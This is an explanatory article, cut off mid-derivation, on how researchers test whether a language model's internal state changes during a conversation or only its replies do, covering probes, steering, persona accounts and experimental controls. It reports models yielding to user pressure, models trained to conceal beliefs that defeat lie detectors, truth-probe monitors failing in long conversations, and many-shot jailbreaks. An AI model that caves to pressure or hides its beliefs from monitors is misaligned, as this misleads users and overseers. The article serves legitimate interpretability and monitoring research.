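# How to tell whether a language model's internal state changes during a conversation or only its replies do

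## What can change inside a language model during a conversation

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time, based on all the text before it. During a conversation, its replies change with what the user writes, and they often describe the change as a person would, with phrases such as "I agree," "I see your point" or "I've reconsidered." Researchers can record the numbers the model computes while processing the conversation and use them to investigate whether anything inside the network changed in the way those phrases imply.

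Suppose a user asks whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and the model answers no. The user objects that space is not perfectly empty and that astronomers have detected pressure waves in the gas between galaxies, so the answer must be yes. The model replies, "You have changed my mind." There may have been a state change, meaning a change in some specified quantity inside the network. In that case, the model would now compute something different whenever the topic comes up, and its answers to other questions about sound and space would change too. Or the reply might show only surface responsiveness, meaning that the model produced the reply that usually follows an objection, while whatever it computes about sound and vacuums stayed the same. People disagree about what a state change would amount to (a revised belief, or a part the model is playing), but on any view it helps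 to know first what in the network can change.

### From text to activations

Most chat models are transformers, networks that process a conversation as one long sequence. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Starting from that vector, every layer of the network reads the current values at each token position and adds to them. This running vector is called the residual stream.

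A model has dozens of layers, and each one does two jobs. Attention comes first: it gathers information from earlier positions and adds it to the current one. When the model processes the word "right" in its reply, attention can bring forward information from the user's objection. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at that single position and adds its own result. In the notation of Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, and leaving out the rescaling steps, a layer turns a token's vector $x$, preceded by a context $C$, into

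$$v = x + \text{Attn}(C, x), \qquad \text{output} = v + \text{MLP}(v).$$

An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

In attention, each position has "key" and "value" vectors. The keys determine how much later positions draw on it, and the values supply the information they receive. Lockwood points out in *KV cache* that these vectors do not change once the model has computed them, because a token depends only on the tokens before it. So the user's objection doesn't change anything the model computed when it first answered no. The model computes new activations at the tokens of the objection and the reply, partly from the old ones. Anyone looking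 for a change of state therefore has to compare two positions, or the same question in two different contexts.

Because the old vectors stay valid, companies store them to save computation. OpenAI describes this cache as saved key-value states, which a later request can reuse if it begins with exactly the same content. Everything in the cache can be recomputed from the text, so it adds no memory of the conversation beyond the text itself. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a help page for the coding tool Claude Code, the model retains nothing between requests, so the program sends the whole conversation again on every turn. The company's developer page, also called *Prompt caching*, gives an example request containing a user's statement that he is called Alex and works on machine learning, the model's greeting, and the user's question about what he said he works on. The model can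 answer because the request includes the first message. Anthropic also states there that the response is identical with or without the cache. By default, entries expire after five minutes without use, and everything must then be recomputed for the next request.

In a later turn, the model can draw only on the text and on what it computes from that text. The text includes more than the user sees. OpenAI puts a hidden system message at the front. Many models also write out private reasoning before they reply. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context by default for its recent models and strips it for some older ones. One of those older models would start the second turn of the vacuum conversation with its earlier "no" in the context, but not the reasoning that led to it. In long sessions, Claude Code can replace the history with a summary, and the model works from that summary from then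 on. A researcher who wants to explain a change needs the exact sequence of tokens, which a copy of the visible chat may not include.

### If the weights are fixed, can anything change?

The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and ordinary use doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on them. Usually, a user's facts and corrections go into the prompt, the model re-reads them on every request, and the system discards them when the session ends (Hernández-Lobato, 2026, *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calls this a waste because what a model works out during a session never gets into the weights.

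The network stays the same during a conversation, but its intermediate results, which are the internal state in question here, change with its input. If the user asks the vacuum question a second time in the same words, attention now brings in vectors from the objection, so the activations for those words are different. If the user opens a new chat, no trace of the objection remains.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, put this reply in exact terms. Write $A(x)$ for what attention passes on for a token $x$ with no context, and $A(C,x)$ for what it passes on with the context $C$ in place. The difference, $\delta = A(C,x) - A(x)$, is the contribution of the context. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. Is there a change to $W$ that would have the same effect as the context? There are many, and the smallest is

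$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W\delta$, so the altered matrix acting on $A(x)$ gives exactly what the original gives on $A(C,x)$. For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, let $A(x)$ be $(1,0)$ and let $A(C,x)$ be $(1,2)$. Then $\delta$ is $(0,2)$, and $\Delta W$ has a single non-zero entry, a 2 in the lower left corner. Adding $\Delta W$ to $W$ gives a matrix that turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,2)$ with no context present. $\Delta W$ has rank 1, the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix, and adding it doesn't affect the output for any input at right angles to $A(x)$.

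Dherin and colleagues tested the full version of the identity, which also adjusts a bias term, on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems. The run with context and the run with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. They also trained the same model's MLP weights in the ordinary way on the examples that had served as context. This reduced the error at a similar pace to supplying the examples as context, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. Goldwaser and colleagues extended the proof to the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral. In one test, they prompted two small Gemma 3 models for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and recomputed altered weights for each token. At sufficient numerical precision, each altered model wrote the same forecast as it had with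 the prompt.

So "the weights are fixed" and "the context temporarily changes the weights" can describe the same computation, and the first description doesn't show that nothing changed. The hardware never carries out this weight update, which is why Dherin and colleagues call it implicit. The update also differs for every token, so the conversation doesn't produce one altered model that could be saved and examined. (Fitting a single change across many tokens can approximate one, which they tried on a one-layer network.) The main limitation is that the equivalence holds for any context and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Even "Good morning" amounts to a weight update in this sense. The theorem therefore doesn't help distinguish a state change from surface responsiveness, because both come with an implicit update.

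### Models that do rewrite their weights

As of December 2026, no widely used chat model appears to change its weights during a conversation, although companies do not publish every detail of how they run their models. The nearest commercial case is Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes collecting billions of tokens of user interactions, retraining the model on them and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. One user's complaint may contribute to the retraining along with everyone else's, but the weights change between versions, not in response to a turn in that user's chat.

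The research system in *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the last matrix of each MLP block as "fast weights", which the model updates while it processes a text. Other designs, including those covered in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026), keep the trained parameters fixed and carry a separate memory that changes with each token. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers. The model edited the weights, and its accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

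If methods like these reached ordinary chat products, the reasoning behind the experiments would change. In an ordinary transformer, the same weights and text produce the same internal state, so a researcher can remove the objection's influence by deleting it, or recreate the state by feeding in the transcript. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes systems that write information from use back into stored states or parameters, where it influences later behaviour. In such a system, the objection could still affect the model after being deleted, and the transcript alone would no longer determine what the model computes. Fast weights that reset with every text are less of a problem because replaying the same tokens rebuilds them.

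### Reading and altering activations

An activation in a large model contains thousands of numbers that nobody can read by eye, so researchers rely on a few tools. Much of their work starts from the idea of a direction, a line in activation space along which some property varies. For example, if activations for true statements such as "Paris is in France" tend to lie further along a line than those for false statements, that line is a truth direction.

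A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions, including the one about sound in a vacuum, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression, in effect a weighted sum of the activations, to separate true answers from false ones. The weights define a direction, and the same probe can score the answers again after an objection.

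Researchers have to choose a property in advance to use a probe, but not to use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each entry stands for from the texts that activate it. For instance, the activation at the end of the user's objection might break down into entries for disagreement, astronomy and correction.

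Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. If adding a vector along the truth direction changes the model's answer back to "no", the answer depends on something that lies along that direction. If the answer stays the same, the probe may have picked up information that the model does not use. The computer scientist David Bau makes the same distinction in his interview with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, where he reduces much of the study of neural networks to what a network knows and what it uses.

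All of these tools rely on a direction or a dictionary entry meaning the same thing at turn ten as at turn one, which may not hold in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering a model in the same way could have opposite effects at different points in one conversation.

### Why the difference matters

Monitoring is the most practical reason to care whether a model's internal state changes. A developer might run a truth probe alongside a model and interrupt whenever the model asserts something the probe scores as false. Lampinen and colleagues fed Gemma a conversation about machine consciousness and found that, by the end, the probe scored false answers to questions on that topic as true and true answers as false, while its scores for answers to general science questions mostly did not flip. A monitor tuned on short, neutral prompts would have passed the wrong answers as true.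 It is hard to tell from this result alone whether the model had changed its view of the facts or the probe had stopped measuring truth, and a developer would need to respond differently in each case.

If a user argues a model out of a correct answer and only the reply changes, the damage may end with that reply. If the model now treats the false claim as true, the error can appear in later advice or code that never mentions the argument. This difference also matters when a user corrects a real mistake, because the correction needs to carry over into the rest of the work.

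Bau describes the reasoning that models write out as another output of the network, which gives some insight into the process but is "not the full story". When a model writes "You have changed my mind", that is also an output. The network learned to write from people, who say this both when they have been persuaded and when they want to end an argument, so the model could write it whether or not its internal state had changed. Experiments are needed to determine whether models can report on their own states at all.

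## Deciding what would count as a real change

Any text added to a conversation changes the activations behind the next reply, whether it is an objection from the user or an unrelated soup recipe. Surface responsiveness must therefore mean that the model's words imply a change in a particular internal quantity when that quantity stayed the same, even though other activations changed.

Replies can differ without even this trivial kind of change. Chat software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. If a researcher runs the same conversation twice and gets "yes" once and "no" once, the activations were the same, apart from rounding errors, until the replies diverged, and the random choice of token caused the difference.

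### Five claims of rising strength

"The model's state changed" can stand for several claims. In order of how much they assert, each with an observation that would refute it, they are:

1. The activations differ. This fails only if the model computes the same numbers with and without the objection, which hardly ever happens unless the software has cut the objection out of the context.
2. A quantity that a probe can read from the activations differs, such as the truth score of "sound can travel through a vacuum". This fails if a probe that still separates true statements from false ones after the objection gives this statement the same score as before.
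3. The difference goes beyond wording and instructions. This fails if the score moves just as far after a message with the same length and vocabulary that gives no reason to change the answer, or after a plain instruction to answer yes.
4. The model uses the quantity. This fails if a researcher steers the quantity back to its earlier value and the model goes on answering yes.
5. The change lasts and carries over to new questions. This fails if, a few turns later, the model answers as it did before the objection, or if it still denies that an astronaut could hear a distant explosion.

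The text and the weights together determine every activation, so the text could in principle explain any shift in the activations. A researcher trying to rule out wording can show that certain simple features of the text don't explain the shift, but that conclusion covers only the features tested.

The claims also don't form a strict sequence in which each implies the ones before it. Suppose a user asks the model to pretend, for a science-fiction story, that sound crosses empty space. The probe score may shift, the model may use the shifted quantity, and the pretence may last fifty turns and extend to the sound of exploding spaceships. Only the comparison with instructions would show that the model was pretending and had not been persuaded. A shift that disappears after two turns can still be a real state change, though one with few consequences.

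### An active concept is not yet a judgment

A probe could measure which concepts are active in a model or what attitudes the model has to propositions. Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the two in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the full proposition doesn't identify the attitude, because a model might represent an outcome as a fact or as a goal.

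After the user objects that sound travels through a vacuum, the concepts of sound, vacuum and travel are almost certainly active in the model, but they would be just as active if the text denied the claim. The model may also represent the whole proposition, but as the user's opinion or as an assumption to explore. "You have changed my mind" implies specifically that the model now treats the proposition as true. Chalmers points out that sparse autoencoders are better suited to listing active concepts than to finding attitudes toward propositions. Probes can target propositions, but whoever trains them has to know which ones are true.

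Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs, which a person keeps even when asleep, from judgments, which are active at a particular moment. In a neural network, he places beliefs in the weights and judgments in the activations. By this division, an ordinary chat can change what a model judges but not what it believes. The division is not sharp, though, because a context can have the same effect as a temporary change of weights. An objection disposes the model to judge differently for as long as it stays in the context.

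Some models give different answers on the same issue depending on the prompt. Chalmers interprets this as the model making different judgments at different times, with no stable belief on the matter. On this reading, a user who argues the model out of its answer hasn't changed a belief. Before raising an objection, an experimenter therefore needs to check that the model gives the same answer under several wordings.

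We can decide what counts as a real change without deciding whether models have minds. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat has, in the sense that it registers one temperature and aims at another. People who accept such attitudes still disagree about what changes when a chat model reverses its answer.

### The model as an author with a character

Some researchers locate the change in a character that the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. By learning to predict huge amounts of text, the model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Marks and colleagues credit this idea to several earlier writers, including Shanahan and colleagues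 (2023). Marks and colleagues think it risky to attribute beliefs to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with people in a novel.

"You have changed my mind" is then a line of dialogue. The network may have continued the story of the same Assistant, who has now heard a good argument, or it may have moved towards a different character who gives in easily. *The Persona Selection Model* states formally that training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further. The paper says that jailbreaks that fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests work because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

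Marks and colleagues describe the main internal evidence for movement between characters, which comes from Lu and colleagues (2025). Lu's team found a direction in activation space with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. Emotional conversations, among others, moved the activations away from that end, and the model behaved less like the Assistant. The same direction exists in models before any assistant training, so the conversations were moving the model through a space of characters it already contained. This shows that a conversation can change which character the model plays, but not that every reversed answer results from such a change.

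Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or the author may be wrong too. A stranger possibility is that the number serves some purpose outside the story, such as a coded message. When a model agrees that sound crosses a vacuum, the same question arises about the network behind the Assistant, and the dialogue alone can't answer it.

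Marks and colleagues leave open how much of the network's behavior the Assistant explains. The network might have aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might resemble an operating system that runs a simulation and has no aims. They also warn that features from early training may be easier to interpret than features that arise later, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is.

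### Context as evidence about something hidden

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the change as an update of probabilities. The model starts with some degree of belief in a hidden concept $c$, for instance that the speaker is a narcissist. Each example in the context is evidence for or against $c$. Steering acts like a change in the starting belief. The natural scale for adding these effects is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of $c$ divided by the probability of its opposite $c'$, on which 0 means even odds. For a context $x$ containing $N$ examples that all fit the concept,

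$$L = \log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p(c\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

The constant $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, and it is negative for a concept to which the model assigns a low probability. The steering strength is $m$, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples. Its size depends on $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count less than earlier ones.

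Take $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$ (numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured ones). With no examples the probability of $c$ is about 2%. Four examples contribute $\sqrt{4}=2$, so $L$ is $-2$ and the probability 12%. Sixteen examples bring $L$ to 0 and the probability to 50%, and thirty-six bring it to 88%. Now add steering with $a=2$ and $m=1$. This raises $L$ by 2 everywhere, and the model needs only four examples to reach even odds. Steering equally hard in the opposite direction raises the requirement to thirty-six. In general the crossing point is

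$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They showed the model up to 128 questions with answers that matched the persona, then asked whether it would say a given statement. They also steered one layer, using the average difference between activations for contrasting answers. They fitted the four constants and predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and actual crossing points at 0.97. Results were similar for three other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, and 0.96 in a task with no persona, where the examples swapped the labels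 for positive, neutral and negative sentences about finance.

Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, regardless of the context. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. The formula fits averages over many contexts better than single runs, so it is weak evidence of what one objection did in one chat.

A more basic problem is that the researchers measured belief by the reply. They assumed that the probability of the persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona, so a model whose replies responded to the examples without any change in belief could produce the same curve as the number of examples grew. The steering results are stronger evidence, because changing the activations at one layer had the same effect as adding a calculable number of examples. This is evidence that the answers depend on something along the steered direction, but not that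 the examples themselves work by moving the activations along it.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) looked directly at a model's activations in a task with a known right answer and no character to play. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the bell curve's mean and spread. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curved path. Probes could identify the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of means further from those two, and steering the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700 made the predictions far too spread out at the halfway point. Steering along the curved path largely avoided this.

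Movement along such a curve could be mistaken for a change in belief. A probe fitted at the start of a conversation may lose accuracy because the state has moved along the curve, even though the model still encodes the same quantity. Sarfati and colleagues studied only numbers, and it's not known whether beliefs about sound and vacuums follow a similar curve.

They also switched the source from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean moved to the new value quickly, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. They compared this with an ideal Bayesian observer, which updates exactly as probability theory requires. Theirs assumes that one fixed source produced all the numbers, so it averages over the whole list. After 300 numbers from the new source its prediction would be

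$$\frac{300\times1000+700\times300}{1300}\approx 392,$$

long after the model had settled near 700. Does the model then break the rules of evidence? It breaks them only for an observer who has ruled out any change of source. One that allowed for switches would also adapt quickly, and the model's own responses became faster when Sarfati and colleagues switched the source repeatedly.

### Doubts about finding beliefs at all

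Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes that seem to read a model's beliefs actually do. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer, on scientific facts they had not seen. When the researchers inserted "not" into those statements, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

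They also tried a method from Burns and colleagues (2022) that needs no labels. It looks for a score that adds up to one across a statement and its negation, as their probabilities should. The resulting probes met this condition almost perfectly but identified the true statement only 50% to 57% of the time. Most had just learned to detect the word "not".

More training data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would be enough. A probe trained on uncontroversial facts could be tracking "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online" rather than just "true", and nothing in the training set would reveal the difference. This is a serious problem for studying persuasion, because an objection that makes a claim sound more widely accepted could change the probe's output without changing the model's estimate of whether the claim is true.

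Levinstein and Herrmann describe an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. His nephew can forecast prices accurately by reversing his predictions. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate information from a model's activations that the model itself doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activation pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A persuasion experiment can test the third condition, because a representation of belief should become inaccurate when a bad argument convinces the model of something false.

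They are sceptical of the instruments, but they reject the argument that a system trained only to predict words can't have beliefs. They compare it to denying that an investor has beliefs because she cares only about profit. Tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, and experiments are needed to find out whether models do it.

Later experiments also support the doubts about instruments. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to conceal beliefs that he could verify from their written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models when those models were prompted to lie, but they did much worse on the trained models. A detector given the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't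 support confident claims about what a model believes.

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, instead questions whether there is a single belief to find. If a book has praise for pizza on page five and for pasta on page 17, he says, it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. The Decoder's article *AI models don't have a unified "self"* traces the comparison to experiments on Claude, which uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If knowledge about sound is divided in the same way, an objection could change how the model judges a statement about sound in a vacuum without changing the knowledge it uses to write a story set in space.

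### Where the views make different predictions

Suppose that, after the user's objection, the model answers yes and the probe now scores that answer as true. If the model has shifted to a more compliant character, it should also give way more easily on subjects the user never argued about, such as a historical date or a sum. The probe scores for those subjects should shift too if that character holds different views about them. A cue that brings back the ordinary Assistant, such as a request for an encyclopedia entry, should restore the original answer even with the objection still in the context. If the model has instead updated only its view about sound and vacuums, its answers on other subjects should stay the same, and the cue should not restore the original answer because the evidence for the update is still in the context.

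Only the belief-updating view makes quantitative predictions. Further evidence should raise the log-odds along a curve fitted in advance, contrary evidence should lower them, and steering should replace a calculable number of examples. When the hidden concept is a persona, as in most of Bigelow and colleagues' tests, this view is hard to distinguish from role-play, because Marks and colleagues also treat the conversation as evidence about which character is speaking. The two views can be distinguished for concepts that are not characters, such as the swapped labels or the mean of a list of numbers, where role-play doesn't easily explain the evidence for the formula and the curved paths.

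Sceptics expect probes trained on different sets of statements to give conflicting results about whether the model changed, and they expect the same conflict when a probe is tested on a claim and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's objections would be much weaker if the results were consistent across all of these tests and the model used the information the probe detects. In Batson's view, even an excellent probe would describe only one of several mechanisms, and a model could keep affirming that sound crosses a vacuum while writing stories in which explosions in space are silent.

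## Setting up the exchange and its controls

To find out whether an objection changed what a model treats as true about sound in a vacuum, a researcher must choose which internal quantity to follow, which questions to ask, and at which token and layer to read the activations before the conversation starts. The researcher then measures before and after the objection, and takes the same measurements in control conversations. The choices must come first because a model has dozens of layers and a long chat has thousands of tokens, so anyone who searches all of them afterwards will find some number that changed.

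### From a quantity to a measurement

Suppose the quantity is the truth margin, the gap between a probe's scores for true and false answers. For $n$ questions it is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{\text{true}})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{\text{false}})\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's raw score for an answer $a$ to a question $q$. Lampinen and colleagues use the sum, and dividing by $n$ makes question sets of different sizes comparable. The margin turns negative when the probe scores the false answers higher than the true ones.

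The true answer needs to be "yes" for half of the test questions. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true, and they filtered the results by hand. With this balance, the average margin doesn't change if the model has merely become more agreeable. If the objection raises the score of every "Yes" by the same amount, the margin rises on questions where yes is true and falls equally where no is true.

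If researchers attach each possible answer in turn and read the activations there, the probe can score both the answer the model would have given and the one it would not. But the answer is already in the text at that point, so the reading can't show what would have led the model to choose it. Researchers should use the same token in every version of the conversation. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues edited a model's earlier replies and compared activations only at the ends of user messages, which were identical in both versions.

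The choice of layer also affects the result. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) studied 14 models answering multiple-choice questions and found that their activations became compressed in the middle layers, and that useful signs of which answer they preferred appeared well after this compression. A reading from too early a layer could therefore miss a change. But trying every layer and reporting the best one exaggerates the result, because some layer will do well by luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which picks the layer using only the training data.

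*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as the change from the model's answers with an empty context to its answers with the accumulated context. This measures the effect of the whole conversation, including the greeting. To isolate the objection's effect, the "before" reading has to come immediately before the objection.

A difference between before and after proves little by itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tested whether models could steer their own activations to earn a higher score. One condition rewarded activations that a probe classified as positive in sentiment, and another rewarded negative ones. In one dataset, the probe's output became more positive over the turns in all three feedback conditions, including the one that rewarded negative sentiment. If the experiment had included only the condition that rewarded positive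 sentiment, the change would have looked like self-control.

### What each control rules out

The simplest rival explanation is that any conversation of that length would have moved the margin. To test this, the researcher replaces the argument about sound with equally long talk about an unrelated topic, such as soup. Experiments on people use the same control. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), some participants talked to a persuader and others talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Li and colleagues instead replaced a model's earlier replies with the filler "Acknowledged", either once per reply or repeated to match the original length. In 264 conversations, the model's final score improved by 0.069 with the short filler and 0.068 with the long one, on a scale from 0 to 1, so shortening the context did not explain the improvement. But repeated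 filler is unusual text, as they note, so ordinary talk about soup is a better match for an argument.

Text about soup doesn't contain the objection's vocabulary. The words "sound", "vacuum" and "travel" might shift the probe whenever they appear near the question, whatever the text says about them. Shuffling the words of the objection keeps the vocabulary and removes the argument. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, includes this control for the same reason. However, shuffled text is gibberish, which may have its own effects. Shuffling larger blocks keeps the grammar but can leave much of the argument intact.

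The probe may also be tracking the answer expected in the conversation, whether or not it's true. Lampinen and colleagues test this by telling the model that it is "opposite day" and that it should answer every question falsely. This instruction gives the model no evidence that sound crosses a vacuum, so if the margin still collapses, the probe was at least partly measuring which answer was expected. One remedy is to include opposite-day examples in the probe's training data, so that it learns a direction that separates true from false under both instructions.

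A story supplies the same claims without asking anyone to accept them. The user requests science fiction in which explosions in space are audible, the model writes it, and the researcher then asks the test questions. If the margin moves as far as it did after the argument, the presence of the claims in the context is enough to explain the shift. (In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model took a role.)

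Researchers also need to know whether it matters that the model wrote its side of the conversation. They can compare an on-policy conversation, in which the model produces its own replies, with a replayed one, in which the model is fed a transcript from elsewhere as if it had taken part. If both move the margin equally, writing the replies was not necessary for the change. With replay, every control can contain exactly the same user messages, but this leaves out any effect that comes from a real user responding to what the model writes.

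Two further controls test the probe. One uses questions on unrelated topics, such as whether the Earth is larger than the Sun. Their margin should stay the same if the objection changed only the model's view of sound. If their margin also falls, the probe may have stopped working in long contexts, or the model may have become unreliable about everything. Only the model's answers can help distinguish between these two explanations, and they can't do so conclusively.

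A text-only baseline tests whether a probe detects anything that can't be predicted from the words alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a thorough version. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier as their probe, on the same data splits, but used only text features: single words, pairs of neighbouring words, short runs of characters, or prompt length. The best of these classifiers became the baseline. *Why2Speak* reports that probes beat such a classifier modestly before the model reasoned in writing and by a wide margin afterwards. Because that classifier used the prompt, the later gap shows that information appeared during the reasoning. Showing that the activations held more information than the written reasoning would require a baseline that also uses the reasoning. Similarly, a fair baseline for persuasion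 has to use both the objection and the reply.

### Measuring without disturbing the conversation

Asking a test question in the middle of an argument changes the argument, because the question and its answer become part of the context for every later turn. Forked measurement avoids this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used forks to train one model to persuade another. The model on the receiving end was Qwen3-14B, playing a character with hidden reasons to resist. Each of its turns had two passes. In the first, it wrote its visible reply. In the second, the software copied the conversation, added a yes-or-no question, let the model produce a single token, and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before discarding the copy. There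 were three questions, each in its own fork: whether the persuader understood the character's worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the character felt more open to the proposal than before. For question $k$ at turn $t$, the reading and the average over all $K=3$ questions are

$$s_{t,k}=p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k}-p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}, \qquad B_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{t,k},$$

and the change credited to a turn is $(B_t-B_{t-1})/2$, which always lies between $-1$ and $1$.

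In one conversation, a lab manager tries to get a senior scientist to replicate a result before publishing it. After two turns, the three readings were $-0.98$, $-1.00$ and $-0.96$, an average of $-0.98$. The manager then proposed a concrete 30-day plan, and the readings became $+0.99$, $-0.64$ and $+1.00$, an average of $+0.45$. The change for that turn was therefore about 0.72, which was most of the change in the conversation.

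These readings come from output probabilities, so they are still a form of reply. They are also nearly all-or-nothing, with 83% of them beyond 0.95 in one direction or the other, which makes gradual change hard to see. Forking works just as well with activations. The researcher adds the vacuum question and each possible answer to a copy of the conversation, reads the truth margin from the activations, and discards the copy. The model can reuse its stored computation for the shared text, so this takes little enough compute to do at every turn.

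Asking a question in a fork keeps it out of the rest of the conversation, but the question can still affect the reading. Lampinen and colleagues could not rule out that posing a question shifts the model's state, for instance by changing the role the model is playing. Asking the same questions in the control conversations cancels this effect only if it is equally large there.

### Separating pressure from evidence

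So far the objection has counted as one thing, but it can contain both a reason and a push. "Astronomers have detected pressure waves in the gas between galaxies" is a reason, even if it doesn't establish that sound crosses a true vacuum. "I'm a physicist, and you should agree with me" is a push. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, give each its own condition. Write $\pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)$ for the model's distribution of replies to a question $Q$, given pressure $P$ and a passage of evidence $C$. Let $C'$ be a passage supporting the opposite answer, and let $\varnothing$ stand for no pressure. Then

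$$\text{pressure independence:}\quad \pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)=\pi(\cdot\mid\varnothing,C,Q),$$

$$\text{evidence responsiveness:}\quad \pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)\neq\pi(\cdot\mid P,C',Q).$$

A test that applies only pressure would pass a model that ignores everything it is told, even though that model fails the condition on evidence. If evidence and pressure always favour the same answer, the test can't show which of them affected the reply. Mohsin and colleagues get the most information from prompts where the two conflict, with an authority asserting one answer and the passage supporting the other. Exact equality is too strict for real replies, so they set thresholds on how far the meaning may drift. The evidence condition, as written, is too lenient. It requires only that the replies differ, so a model that moved away from the evidence would pass, and a researcher should also check the direction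 of the change.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, turn the idea into a design with four conversations per scenario: evidence or an uninformative substitute, combined with pressure or a neutral mention of the same person. They applied it to replies, but the subtraction works equally well for a truth margin. If $M_{ep}$ is the margin with evidence present ($e=1$) or absent ($e=0$) and pressure present ($p=1$) or absent ($p=0$), the two effects are

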